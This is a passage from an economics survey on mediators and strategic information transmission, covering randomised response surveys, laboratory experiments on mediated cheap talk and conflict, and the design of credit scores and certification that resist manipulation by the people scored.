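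A chain of mediators works differently when the sender can commit to an experiment, as in Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022), each mediator can garble the information they receive before passing it on. An optimal strategy for the sender is to choose information that nobody further along the chain would want to garble.

### Several informed parties

A mediator may also serve several people who each have private information and each make a decision. Regulators worry about this when competitors send private data to the same pricing software. RealPage, for example, used data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Dai and Merotto ask when firms in such a market would report truthfully to a mediator who then recommends a price to each of them.

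Any firm that sells above cost gains when its rivals charge more, so it wants to send whichever report will raise their prices. The mediator cannot pay firms to report honestly, but she can offer them information about their rivals. A firm may accept the less favourable prices it expects after an honest report if it also learns more about what its rivals will do.

Whether this is possible depends on what the firms know. Suppose each firm privately knows its own costs. A high-cost firm has a thinner profit margin, so it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals raise their prices. Firms would therefore report honestly only if rivals charged less, on average, after a report of high costs. But high-cost firms charge more, and a rival that learned a firm's costs were high would want to charge more too. Dai and Merotto prove that no mediator can convey any information in this case, however costs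 are distributed.

If firms instead know their own demand, a firm with high demand wants to charge more and also gains more when its rivals do, so it has more reason than a low-demand firm to report high demand. Communication is possible if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator sets a cutoff, and when all firms report demand below it, she sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand may learn something useful but expects lower prices from its rivals, while one that reports high demand gets higher rival prices and no extra information. Only a firm with sufficiently weak demand will accept lower rival prices in exchange for the chance of information, so a general rise in demand, or a fall in costs, can end communication.

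Public announcements can't achieve this. A firm hears its rivals' announcements whatever it says, so admitting to low demand gets it no extra information. In Dai and Merotto's model of price competition with private demand, public talk conveys nothing if firms charge more than their marginal cost, even where a mediator could help. When the mediator conveys something, no firm loses on average, whatever its demand, and at least one such arrangement makes every firm strictly better off. These gains are in the firms' profits, and customers aren't players in the game.

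## Do people in experiments respond to mediators as predicted?

For a mediator to work as the theory predicts, senders have to believe that the garbling protects them, receivers have to follow recommendations that they know are sometimes wrong, and both have to expect the honest equilibrium even when a pooling one exists. Economists have tested this in laboratories, mostly with students playing for money. In experiments on direct cheap talk, senders tend to reveal more than theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, call this overcommunication. A mediator may therefore add less in practice than in theory, at least among inexperienced players.

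### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people about things they would rather hide, such as drug use or tax evasion. The respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows 1 to 4, she answers "Do you have this trait?" If it shows 5 or 6, she answers "Are you free of this trait?" Nobody else knows which question she answered, so a "yes" does not prove that she has the trait. But if everyone is truthful and a share π of people have the trait, the share who say "yes" is (2/3)π + (1/3)(1 − π) = (1 + π)/3. If 43.3% say "yes", the surveyor can work out that 30% have the trait.

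A mediator garbles the message after the sender has chosen it, but in this technique the sender sees the die before answering and can still lie. The technique therefore works only if people have some preference for honesty. In the model in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013), a respondent gains ρ by answering truthfully and loses an amount equal to the probability that others, after seeing her answer, assign to her having the trait.

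Suppose half of the respondents have the sensitive trait. Under direct questioning, honest answers would set the probability that a respondent has it to 0 or 1, so everyone is honest only if ρ is at least 1. If ρ is 1/2 or less, the answers convey nothing. With Warner's die, honest answers set the probability to 1/3 or 2/3, so a ρ of 1/3 is enough for everyone to be honest.

Blume and colleagues measure how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. If ρ is 0.6, direct questioning can convey at most 0.19 bits, and randomised response with the best odds can convey 0.28. If ρ is above about 0.74, honest randomised answers convey less than direct answers that include some lies, provided the surveyor knows how often people lie. At 0.9, the randomised answers convey 0.71 bits and the direct answers 0.74. Randomised response also has equilibria in which people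 are less honest, and in this range these convey as much as direct questioning, so in theory its best equilibrium is never worse.

Subjects earned a reward for telling the truth that was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning but large enough when the question was randomised. They told the truth significantly more often when it was randomised. But the 2013 version of the paper found that randomisation significantly reduced the information in their answers, so the extra truth-telling did not make up for the noise. The published version, *Eliciting private information with noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019), finds that people became more truthful even when the truth made them look worse. However, equilibria with some lying fitted their behaviour better than fully honest equilibria did.

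A little lying biases the estimate more here than under direct questioning because the surveyor has to correct for the noise, and the correction magnifies any error. In the example above, 20% of all respondents have the trait and draw the question about having it. If a quarter of them say "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 43.3% to 38.3%, and the estimate falls from 30% to 15%. If a quarter of people with the trait lied under direct questioning, the estimate would be 22.5%.

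People without the trait may lie too. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that respondents can worry that others will read an innocuous answer as an admission. Someone without the trait who rolls a 5 is supposed to say "yes", which sounds like a confession. If half the people in this position said "no", the surveyor in the example would estimate that −5% of people had the trait. In several of the experiments, randomised response gave lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions.

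Noise may work better when the sender doesn't control it. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) study informants who fear retaliation. They predict that randomised response will do no better than direct questioning, because an informant can still choose the safer answer, and that "hard garbling", where the survey itself distorts some of the answers, will convey more. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling improved communication. Blume and colleagues note in a review of this work that randomised response also did better than Chassang and Zehnder expected.

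### A mediator for cheap talk

Blume and colleagues tested hard garbling in a cheap-talk game much like the carrier pigeon's, with 456 undergraduates in Hong Kong. Half were senders and half were receivers, and they played 60 rounds with randomly changing partners. With labels that match the pigeon example, and the sender's payoff first, the payoffs were:

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
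| B | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

The states were equally likely, so a receiver who knew nothing else would choose Y and expect a payoff of 95. In two of the five treatments, messages went straight to the receiver, so honesty was not an equilibrium, just as with a pigeon that always arrives. In the other three, a computer mediator passed on every report of B but changed half of the reports of A to B. This had the same effect as losing the pigeon half the time, so honesty became an equilibrium.

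The predictions and the results for the last ten rounds were:

| | Direct, predicted | Direct, observed | Mediated, predicted | Mediated, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders in A who report A | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Senders in B who report B | 0% | 12% | 100% | 75% |
| Receivers who choose X after "A" | 0% | 13% | 100% | 68% |
| Receiver's average payoff | 95 | 85.6 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Sender's average payoff | 95 | 80.9 | 107.5 | 85.8 |

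Without a mediator, senders overcommunicated at first. In the first ten rounds, 39% of those in state B admitted it, but this share shrank as they learned that honesty didn't benefit them. With the mediator, 79% of senders in state B were honest at the start, and this share hardly changed.

The mediator raised the receivers' average payoff by 4.8 points, close to the predicted 5. But receivers earned almost 10 points less than predicted, with or without a mediator. They could have averaged 95 by ignoring every message and choosing Y.

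Receivers with a mediator also gained for a different reason than the theory predicts. X is the better reply to "A" only if fewer than 2/9 (about 22%) of senders in state B claim to be in A. That share was 21% in the first ten rounds and 25% in the last ten. On these averages, a receiver who heard "A" near the end would have expected 96 from X and 98 from Y, so the mediator's messages no longer helped him choose. Receivers did become warier, with the share choosing X after "A" falling from 83% to 68%. They still earned more than receivers in direct talk, largely because choosing X after "A" lost them only about 2 points, compared with about 36 in direct talk. Honesty varied a good deal between sessions, however, and in some of them receivers would have done better to follow the mediator to the end.

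### Mediating a conflict

Only the sender had private information in the Hong Kong experiment, but both sides have it in a model of conflict by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani (2015). Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this model at Columbia University in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020).

Two players dispute a resource worth 100. Each is privately either strong or weak. If they fight, the resource shrinks to 70. Players of equal strength then get 35 each, while a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one. A mediator asks each of them in confidence how strong they are. She then either recommends a division, which both must accept, or walks out, which means that they fight. When half of all players are strong, the most peaceful rule is:

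| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise she walks out |

If everyone is honest and accepts the mediator's recommendations, they avoid a fight 87.5% of the time. The threat to walk out keeps weak players honest, since they would get nothing from fighting a strong opponent. A weak player's expected payoff is 43.75 whether they are honest or claim to be strong.

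The mediator also has to keep strong players unsure of their opponent's strength. A strong player who knew that her opponent was weak would reject 50 and fight for 70. But she also gets an offer of 50 when her opponent is strong, so when she hears it she thinks he is weak with probability 3/7. Fighting would then give her 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, so she is just willing to accept. Direct talk can't produce this uncertainty, because an honest message would reveal her opponent's strength.

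If only a third of players are strong, the best rule hides nothing. The mediator recommends 50–50 to two weak players and 70–30 to three quarters of unequal pairs, and walks out on everyone else. The predicted rate of peace falls to 77.8%, even though there are fewer strong players. Weak opponents are more common, so bluffing is more tempting and the mediator has to walk out more often to deter it. The mediator's value also depends on what the parties are hiding. Casella and colleagues cite Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2010), who find in a very similar model that mediation can't improve on direct talk if each side's secret is its cost of fighting.

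The experiment had 12 sessions of 12 subjects. In half of the sessions, each player was strong with probability 1/2, and in the other half with probability 1/3. Every subject played 20 rounds of direct talk and 20 with a computer that followed the best rule, which stayed on display throughout. They also played rounds in which another subject acted as mediator and could respond however he or she liked. Weak players admitted their weakness at these rates:

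| Chance of being strong | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% |

The computer roughly doubled honesty among weak players, as the theory would suggest, though honesty remained well below the predicted 100%. But peace was no more frequent than with direct talk.

Casella and colleagues trace part of this failure to the need to keep strong players uncertain about their opponents' strength. Suppose players are strong with probability 1/2 and one weak player in ten claims to be strong. A strong player who gets an offer of 50 then has slightly more reason to think her opponent is weak than if no one lied, so she expects 50.3 from fighting. She gains only 0.3 by refusing, but if every strong player refused equal splits, the rate of peace would fall from 87.5% to about 53%. In the experiment, players refused less often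 than equilibrium would require, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

That can't explain the sessions with fewer strong players, where the rule hid nothing and peace was still no more common than under direct talk. Casella and colleagues point out that many ways of playing barely reduce a player's own earnings but lead to a lot of conflict. Two thirds of weak players earned within 5% of the most they could have, given how others behaved. Only a tenth to a fifth would have come that close by playing at random. Weak players were responding sensibly to their incentives, but the best rule gives them almost no reason to avoid the choices that lead to fights.

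### Where play goes wrong

John and colleagues' respondents show the clearest signs of distrust, although they worried about how others would read their answers rather than whether the noise was real. Senders in the Hong Kong and Columbia experiments responded strongly to the protection a mediator gave them. Those who didn't may have overlooked it. Under direct talk, a shrewd sender in state B claims to be in A, and a receiver who hears "B" believes it and chooses Z. With the mediator, senders in B still claimed to be in A 25% of the time, and receivers who heard "B" still chose Z 23% of the time, so Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated mediated talk as if it were direct. Their later survey describes a similar result from a persuasion experiment by Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego (2022), in which some senders who could commit behaved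 as if they couldn't.

Receivers strayed from the predictions more than senders did. About four fifths of senders in the mediated treatments made the predicted choice at least 70% of the time, compared with about three fifths of receivers. Some of the receivers' caution after "A" was reasonable, given how many senders lied, but no belief about the senders could justify choosing Z after "B". Even if every sender were honest, Z would give the receiver 80 on average and Y would give him 93.

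Whether a group finds the honest equilibrium seems to depend on how the mediator's rule is worded. The 2019 version of the Hong Kong study found that it made no difference whether messages described the state or named an action. The published version, *Mediated talk: An experiment* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), adds that mediation fails to improve communication when the language doesn't fit the rule. Its preferred explanation is that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then consider how others would respond to it. When honest reports are already the best choice under the mediator's rule, this reasoning leads people to the honest equilibrium. At Columbia, some sessions settled into an equilibrium that was less peaceful than the best one.

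The two mediators also differed in how much room they left for error. In Hong Kong, changing 30% of A reports to B would have been enough, and would have raised the receivers' predicted payoff from 100 to 102. The experimenters chose 50% to give receivers a clear reason to follow the mediator. The Columbia computer used the exact optimum, which left weak players indifferent about lying and, when half of the players were strong, strong players indifferent about fighting.

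The mediator in those sessions could have used a more forgiving rule. Suppose it recommended 70–30 to 90% of unequal pairs and 50–50 to the other 10%, and recommended 50–50 to only a fifth of pairs who both claimed to be strong. A weak player would then expect to get 41 by being honest and 39 by lying, and strong players would accept equal splits as long as no more than half of the weak players lied. The predicted rate of peace would be 80% instead of 87.5%. Nobody has tested that rule at Columbia, and results from the sessions where nothing was hidden suggest that reassuring strong players would not be enough by itself.

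## How should a score be built when the people scored know the formula?

A credit-scoring company measures what borrowers do, such as how much of their credit limits they use, rather than asking them what they know, as the mediators in the experiments did. It then combines the measurements into one number. Borrowers who know the formula can change their behaviour to raise their scores. For example, a borrower can spread her spending over several cards to use a smaller share of each limit, without becoming any more likely to repay. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

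Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, works out which formula leads to the most accurate decisions when the people scored know the formula. In his model, a company tells everyone, including borrowers, its formula but gives the lender only the score, not the measurements behind it.

### How borrowers respond

The sender is a borrower and the receiver is a lender who wants to predict her quality θ, such as how reliably she will repay. The scoring company, which is the intermediary, measures several features of her. Each feature xⱼ has an intrinsic level ηⱼ, the value it would take if she did nothing about it, and she can add a distortion dⱼ:

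xⱼ = ηⱼ + dⱼ

The lender makes a decision y, such as the size of a loan, and loses (y − θ)². The borrower wants y to be as high as possible, but distorting her features is costly. Her payoff is

y − Σⱼ dⱼ² / (2δⱼ)

where δⱼ is her ability to distort feature j. Distortion never changes her quality, so the model leaves out ratings that encourage people to improve.

Suppose the decision puts a weight wⱼ on feature j. One more unit of distortion raises the decision by wⱼ and raises the borrower's cost by dⱼ/δⱼ. She stops when the two are equal, so

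dⱼ = wⱼ δⱼ

Her distortion is the weight times her ability.

If all borrowers have the same ability, the lender loses no information. With a weight of 0.5 and an ability of 1, every borrower adds 0.5 to the feature and the lender subtracts it. The effort is wasted, but a borrower who stopped would look worse than she is, because the lender would still subtract 0.5 from her figure.

The lender loses information when borrowers differ in their ability to distort the score. With the same weight, a borrower with an intrinsic level of 11 and an ability of 1 ends up at 11.5, as does a borrower with an intrinsic level of 10 and an ability of 3. The lender can't tell them apart, even after subtracting the average distortion from both. Higher stakes make this worse because they multiply everyone's distortion, which widens the differences in distortion between borrowers.

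### The lender's commitment problem

Take a single feature. Suppose quality has variance 1, the intrinsic level has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Ability has variance 1 and is unrelated to either of them. Since each borrower adds wδ, the feature that the lender sees has variance 2 + w². His most accurate response is to weight it by its covariance with quality divided by its variance. Under full disclosure, the weight that borrowers expect must also be the one he wants to use:

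w = 1 / (2 + w²)

This gives a weight of 0.453 and a loss of 0.547. If nobody could distort, the weight and the loss would both be 0.5.

The lender could do better by committing to put less weight on the feature. If he commits to a weight w, his loss is 1 − 2w + 2w² + w⁴, which reaches its minimum of 0.544 at w = 0.424. But borrowers distort less at that weight, so given their behavior, he would then prefer a weight of 0.459. If borrowers anticipate this, they distort more, and the two sides end up back at 0.453.

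A linear score can't solve this problem when there is only one feature, because a lender who knows the formula can calculate the feature from the score. The score therefore reveals as much as the feature itself.

### How one number hides several features

With two or more features, the lender can't recover the features from the score, because many combinations produce the same score. Ball's main example has two features, which we can call history (how long the borrower has had credit) and unused credit (how much of her limits she leaves free). Quality again has variance 1, and each feature's intrinsic level equals quality plus an independent error of variance 1. Borrowers' ability to distort a feature varies more for unused credit (standard deviation 2) than for history (standard deviation 1).

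For the lender to take the score at face value, as the obedience constraint requires, expected quality must rise by exactly 1 when the score rises by 1. Under full disclosure, each weight has to be right by itself. With a score, only the total has to be right, which gives the company some freedom in dividing the weight between the features. Solving the model for each arrangement gives:

| Arrangement | Weight on history | Weight on unused credit | Lender's loss |
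|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Best linear score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
| Commitment to a linear decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |
| No distortion possible | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |

The best score lowers the lender's loss by only 0.0006, or 0.15%, compared with disclosure. Distortion raises the loss under disclosure by 0.0437, and the score removes little more than 1% of that increase. A binding decision rule removes about 5%. The score's gain stays small even with more extreme numbers. If nobody could distort history and the ability to distort unused credit had a standard deviation of 10, the best score would lower the loss from 0.429 to 0.423.

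Suppose one borrower gains a point of history and another gains 1.28 points of unused credit. Both scores rise by 0.350. A lender who saw the features would raise his decision by 0.335 for the extra history and by 0.371 for the extra unused credit. For a lender who sees only the score, raising it by 0.350 in both cases is the right response on average. If he could look at the features after borrowers had responded to the score, his loss would fall to 0.3758. But if borrowers expected him to look, they would behave as they do under disclosure, and his loss would be 0.3770.

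The score puts about 5% more weight on history, and about 6% less on unused credit, than a lender would if he could see both features. Underweighting a feature discourages borrowers from distorting it. A lender who sees the features takes the distortion as given, but the company takes into account that a higher weight will increase it. But the company can't underweight both features. If it cut both weights by a tenth, the lender would notice that quality varied more than the score did, and would scale the score back up.

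Ball shows which features to underweight when the errors in the intrinsic levels are independent. Each feature has a ratio, which is the cube of the standard deviation of its error divided by the standard deviation of ability. The lower the ratio, the more the score should underweight the feature, relative to what a lender who saw it would choose. In the example, the ratio is 1 for history and 1/2 for unused credit. If the ratios were equal, as they would be here if the error in unused credit had a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 1, disclosure would be as good as the best linear score. Such ties are rare, so in theory a score almost always helps, even if only slightly.

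If average ability is the same for both features, borrowers put about 1% more effort into distortion under the best score than under disclosure, because the added weight on history increases their effort more than the reduced weight on unused credit lowers it. Under a binding decision rule, they put in about 8% less.

Adding noise to the score doesn't help either, unlike the noise added by many of the mediators described earlier. Borrowers in this model care only about the average decision, so random error leaves their incentives unchanged and makes the lender's decisions worse. This result covers only scores that are linear on average. Ball finds that when there is a single feature and abilities differ enough, the lender could do better in an equilibrium that punishes borrowers unless their feature takes one of two exact values. He considers this unrealistic because borrowers would need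 perfect control over the feature and no way to opt out.

Like the earlier summaries, the score stops working if the lender can see the underlying data, for example by buying the borrower's full credit file. Ball's model also assumes a single scoring company, which he considers a fair approximation of the American market because FICO has about 90% of it. He leaves open whether competing companies could preserve any of the gain.

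### Promising to under-react

A decision-maker with market power may be able to commit directly to a decision rule. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a decision-maker who sees a single feature and wants his decision to match the person's intrinsic level. In the paper's main example, the intrinsic level and the ability to distort the feature each have variance 1 and are unrelated.

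A naive designer estimates a weight of 1 from data collected before anyone had a reason to distort it. Once people respond, his loss is 1, the same as if he had ignored the data. If he keeps re-estimating until the weight stops changing, he reaches a weight of 0.68 and a loss of 0.318. The best weight he could commit to is 0.59, which gives a loss of 0.289. If he re-estimated at that point, he would get 0.74, so he must resist raising the weight.

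Cutting the weight helps because the gain from better data outweighs the harm from using them less well. At 0.68, the designer is making the best use of the data he has, and his loss changes little near that minimum, so a slight cut does almost no harm through poorer use. But the cut also reduces distortion, which improves the data in direct proportion to the cut. At 0.59, poorer use of the data adds 0.031 to his loss, while better data reduce it by 0.060.

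The gain from commitment can be much larger when people with low intrinsic levels distort the most. This might be true of online sellers, if those with poor products are also the most willing to buy fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik construct cases in which the re-estimated rule is almost worthless and the best binding rule is almost perfect.

The advice to react less strongly than the re-estimated rule reverses if the designer values the ability to distort. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because that skill will help them later. If it cares enough about the skill, it should react more strongly to test scores than the re-estimated rule would. A firm that benefits directly from higher measured output may also want to react more strongly.

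Competition makes it hard for a bank to keep a promise to underuse credit data, because it would lose business to banks that used the data fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle on the re-estimated rule. For credit scores, they suggest giving more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history relative to her current use of credit, if history is harder to manipulate.

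### A field test in Kenya

Many firms respond to gaming by keeping their rule secret and re-estimating it from time to time. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulate this with three features, one of which is highly predictive but easy to manipulate. A standard regression has a squared error of 3,961 once people respond to it. One re-estimation cuts the error to 626 and three cut it to 4.4, but after 1,000 it is still 1.96, slightly above the 1.94 that a rule anticipating manipulation achieves from the start. If the firm re-estimates using only the latest data, its weights keep swinging back and forth.

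To build such a rule, the designer needs to know how hard each feature is to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues measured this difficulty in Nairobi, with 1,557 people who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some lenders in Kenya already use such data to decide who gets a loan. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid cash rewards through the app.

In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed their normal behaviour. In others they were paid for one action, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text they sent. Their responses showed that texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People also differed in how easily they could game the system, which is the kind of inequality that destroys information in Ball's model. The 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as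 the 10th.

Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were high earners. Some participants faced a standard rule and others a robust one that took manipulation into account. The standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Given the estimated costs, that rule would lead a typical person to make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule paid almost the same for calls, 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and added a similar one for evening texts.

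To test the effect of secrecy, the experiment told some participants only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and could try out different behaviour on a calculator. People who didn't know the formula tended to change their behaviour in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who knew it made more calls and sent fewer texts, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

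The researchers ran similar contests for intelligence and overall phone activity. Across all three targets, the typical error in the payments (the square root of the mean squared error) was:

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. When both formulas were public, the robust one had 13% less error. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by no more than 8%, comparing the public robust formula with the secret standard one. But the robust formula also had less error when both were secret, and making it public raised its error by 13%.

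These figures come from fairly small groups of 216 to 252 weekly observations each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For income, the secret standard rule had an error of $3.24, compared with $3.55 in the weeks without incentives, although secrecy should at best have left the error unchanged. The app's guesses were also weak before any incentives were added, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

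*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, gives revised predictions from the model of behaviour in an appendix. For income, the model predicts an error of $3.57 for a secret standard rule, $3.88 if that rule is public and $3.59 for a public robust rule. Using a public robust rule instead of a secret standard one would therefore add only two cents to the error. For intelligence, all the predicted errors are within two cents of each other. The researchers also estimated the costs of manipulation from a survey with hypothetical questions, which is much cheaper than an experiment. The resulting rule for income has a predicted error of $3.64, so it keeps about four fifths of the robust rule's advantage over the public standard rule.

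The payments in Nairobi followed a fixed formula, and nobody could revise them after seeing the data. The experiment therefore supports committing to a decision rule that accounts for manipulation. It doesn't test Ball's claim that a score can help a lender who is free to decide as he likes.

### Does secrecy work better?

Hiding the formula from borrowers is different from hiding borrowers' features from the lender, and only the latter can stand in for commitment. Ball notes that keeping the formula secret could raise or lower accuracy. If secrecy makes every borrower expect to gain less from distorting their features, they will distort them less. But borrowers may also form different beliefs about the formula, so those with the same ability to distort may do so by different amounts. For example, if two borrowers each have an ability of 2, and one believes the weight is 0.3 while the other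 believes it is 0.6, they will distort by 0.6 and 1.2.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a public rule with a secret one that people try to infer from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. Even a small mistake in people's beliefs about the secret rule can make this difference large.

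Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a bank wants to approve those with at least 6. Raising a score by one point costs an applicant 1, and approval is worth 2. The bank expects applicants to raise their scores, so it sets its threshold at 8. If the threshold is public, everyone between 6 and 8 raises their score to 8 and passes. For anyone below 6, reaching 8 costs more than approval is worth, so the bank makes no mistakes.

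Suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 7.9 when it is actually 8. Those between 6 and 7.9 raise their scores to 7.9 and fail. Those between 7.9 and 8 think they already pass, so they do nothing and fail too. Only 1% of applicants start between the believed and true thresholds, but the bank wrongly rejects 20% of all applicants, which is half of those who qualify. If applicants had believed the threshold was 8.1, only the 1% between 6 and 6.1 would have been wrongly rejected.

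Ghalme and colleagues prove that such misunderstandings change results only for people who would have passed under a public rule. Whether the bank gains or loses therefore depends on whether these people are qualified. In the example they all are, because the bank had already allowed for manipulation, so secrecy hurts it. Secrecy could have helped if the bank had naively set its threshold at 6. With a public threshold, unqualified people between 4 and 6 would raise their scores and pass. If the threshold were secret and they believed it was 5.9, they would stop just short and fail.

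The bank's deeper problem is that it no longer knows how applicants will respond. If it could predict their beliefs, it could adjust its threshold, and Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual methods would then work. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, they find that the price of opacity can be high in practice and that secrecy does the most harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer other applicants to learn from.

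### Telling people part of the rule

A firm can also publish some facts about its rule and keep the rest secret. FICO, for example, guards its exact formula but explains in general terms what goes into a score. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that truthfully rules out some of the formulas people think it might be using.

In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs as much as approval is worth. The firm uses a threshold of 2, the strictest available. If it discloses this threshold, everyone above 1 raises their score to 2, and the firm is right about only 55% of people.

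Suppose instead that applicants think the threshold is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and raises the chance of approval by only 0.1, so people who start below 1.8 never go that far. Someone who starts at 1.8 or above already expects to pass with probability 0.9, so she raises her score to 2 only if she starts within 0.1 of it, which means that she is qualified. The firm therefore approves all the qualified applicants and no one else.

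In this case, saying nothing does just as well, because applicants considered only these two thresholds possible. Partial disclosure does better than silence if they also consider a third possible. Suppose they give probability 0.5 to a threshold of 0.5, 0.45 to 1.8 and 0.05 to 2. If the firm says nothing, only applicants within 0.05 of the top will make the final effort, so it rejects half of the qualified. If it rules out the threshold of 0.5, applicants again give probability 0.9 to 1.8 and 0.1 to 2, and everyone who is qualified passes.

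The improvement from 55% to 100% is less impressive than it looks. Only 5% of applicants are qualified, so a firm that rejected everyone would be right 95% of the time, though the model rules this out. The firm also relies on applicants wrongly believing that 1.8 is the most likely threshold. If it made their beliefs accurate by using 1.8 nine times out of ten, it would approve most people between 0.9 and 1.9 and again be right only 55% of the time. Applicants who could see many past decisions would eventually work out that the threshold was always 2.

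Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best information to reveal is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when the firm knows what applicants believe. They do find efficient methods for applicants who consider all the possible thresholds equally likely.

### Tests that people can falsify

A designer who expects cheating can also change the test. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) study a sender who can falsify the inputs to a test before a receiver decides whether to approve her. The best tests in their model set a higher standard than the receiver requires and give some unqualified people a chance of passing without cheating.

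Raising the value of approval from 2 to 6 in the earlier bank example shows why this works. Everyone above 4 would cheat to get approved, even if the public threshold were 10, the highest possible score. The bank would then wrongly approve the 20% of applicants between 4 and 6.

Suppose the test still passes everyone who scores 10 but also passes people between 4 and 6 at random, with a chance that rises steadily from zero at 4 to one third at 6. Anyone between 6 and 10 fails. An applicant whose true score is 5 has a one-in-six chance of passing if she does nothing. Approval is worth 6 to her, so that chance is worth 1. Cheating her way to 10 would get her approved at a cost of 5, which also leaves her with 1, so she gains nothing by it. Qualified applicants still prefer to raise their scores to 10. The bank now wrongly approves only 3.3% of applicants. About 92% of those who pass are qualified,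 so the bank wants to follow the test's result.

Noise helps here because the bank can only say yes or no, and a chance of approval gives it an option in between. The lender in Ball's model doesn't need this because it can already vary the size of a loan.

### The case for and against publishing

A public rule lets the designer predict how people will respond, and it keeps qualified people from failing because they misjudged the threshold. It also gives everyone the same information, whatever their connections. Europe has a legal reason for disclosure too, since, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

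A scoring formula is also hard to keep secret. Ghalme and colleagues describe a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the formula used by SCHUFA, the country's main credit scorer. A rule that works only while it is secret can fail suddenly, and the lender may not notice from its losses until years later. Björkegren and colleagues therefore suggest making even secret rules somewhat robust to manipulation.

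The strongest argument against publishing a formula applies to those that were not designed to withstand publication, like the standard formula in Nairobi. Publication is also hard to reverse, because once some people know the formula, it can spread to everyone. A firm can estimate the damage in advance by paying people to change individual behaviours, as researchers did in Nairobi, without revealing which ones its formula uses.

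Even a robust public rule can be expensive for the people being scored. In the example with a threshold of 8, the bank made no mistakes, but every qualified applicant between 6 and 8 had to pay to raise her score. On average, these applicants spent half of what approval was worth to them, and the bank learned nothing it wouldn't have learned from honest scores.

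## Why do certifiers report only coarse grades, and who gains?

A manufacturer usually has to apply for an environmental label and can choose not to if the result would be unflattering, whereas a borrower has a credit score whether she wants one or not. Certifiers that rely on applications often measure quality finely but report it coarsely. The American Energy Star label, for example, requires a third party to measure a product's energy use, but shows only that the product met a threshold. Economists have two main explanations. One is that a certifier reports little because that is the most profitable way to sell certificates. The other is that a certifier that cares only about informing the public reports coarsely so that more sellers apply.

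### A certificate that says only "tested"

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can discover a seller's quality and chooses what to reveal to buyers. He finds that in a class of markets the certifier reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard, yet can capture a large share of the surplus.

Suppose a seller (the sender) knows the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The product's quality is its value to buyers (the receivers), who pay the value they expect. Without a certifier, every seller gets 1/2. Suppose a certifier then offers a certificate that says only "tested", for a fee of 1/2. If every seller with quality above 0 buys one, certified products are worth 1/2 on average and sell for 1/2. Buyers infer that a product without a certificate has quality 0, so they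 pay nothing for it. A seller who pays the fee gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and one who refuses also gets 0, so sellers are willing to pay. The certifier takes the whole value of the market. Buyers learn nothing about the certified products, but the price they pay still equals the products' average value.

Buyers' suspicion of uncertified products is reasonable here because, as Celik and Strausz (2026) point out in *Informative Certification*, the seller with quality 0 does go without a certificate.

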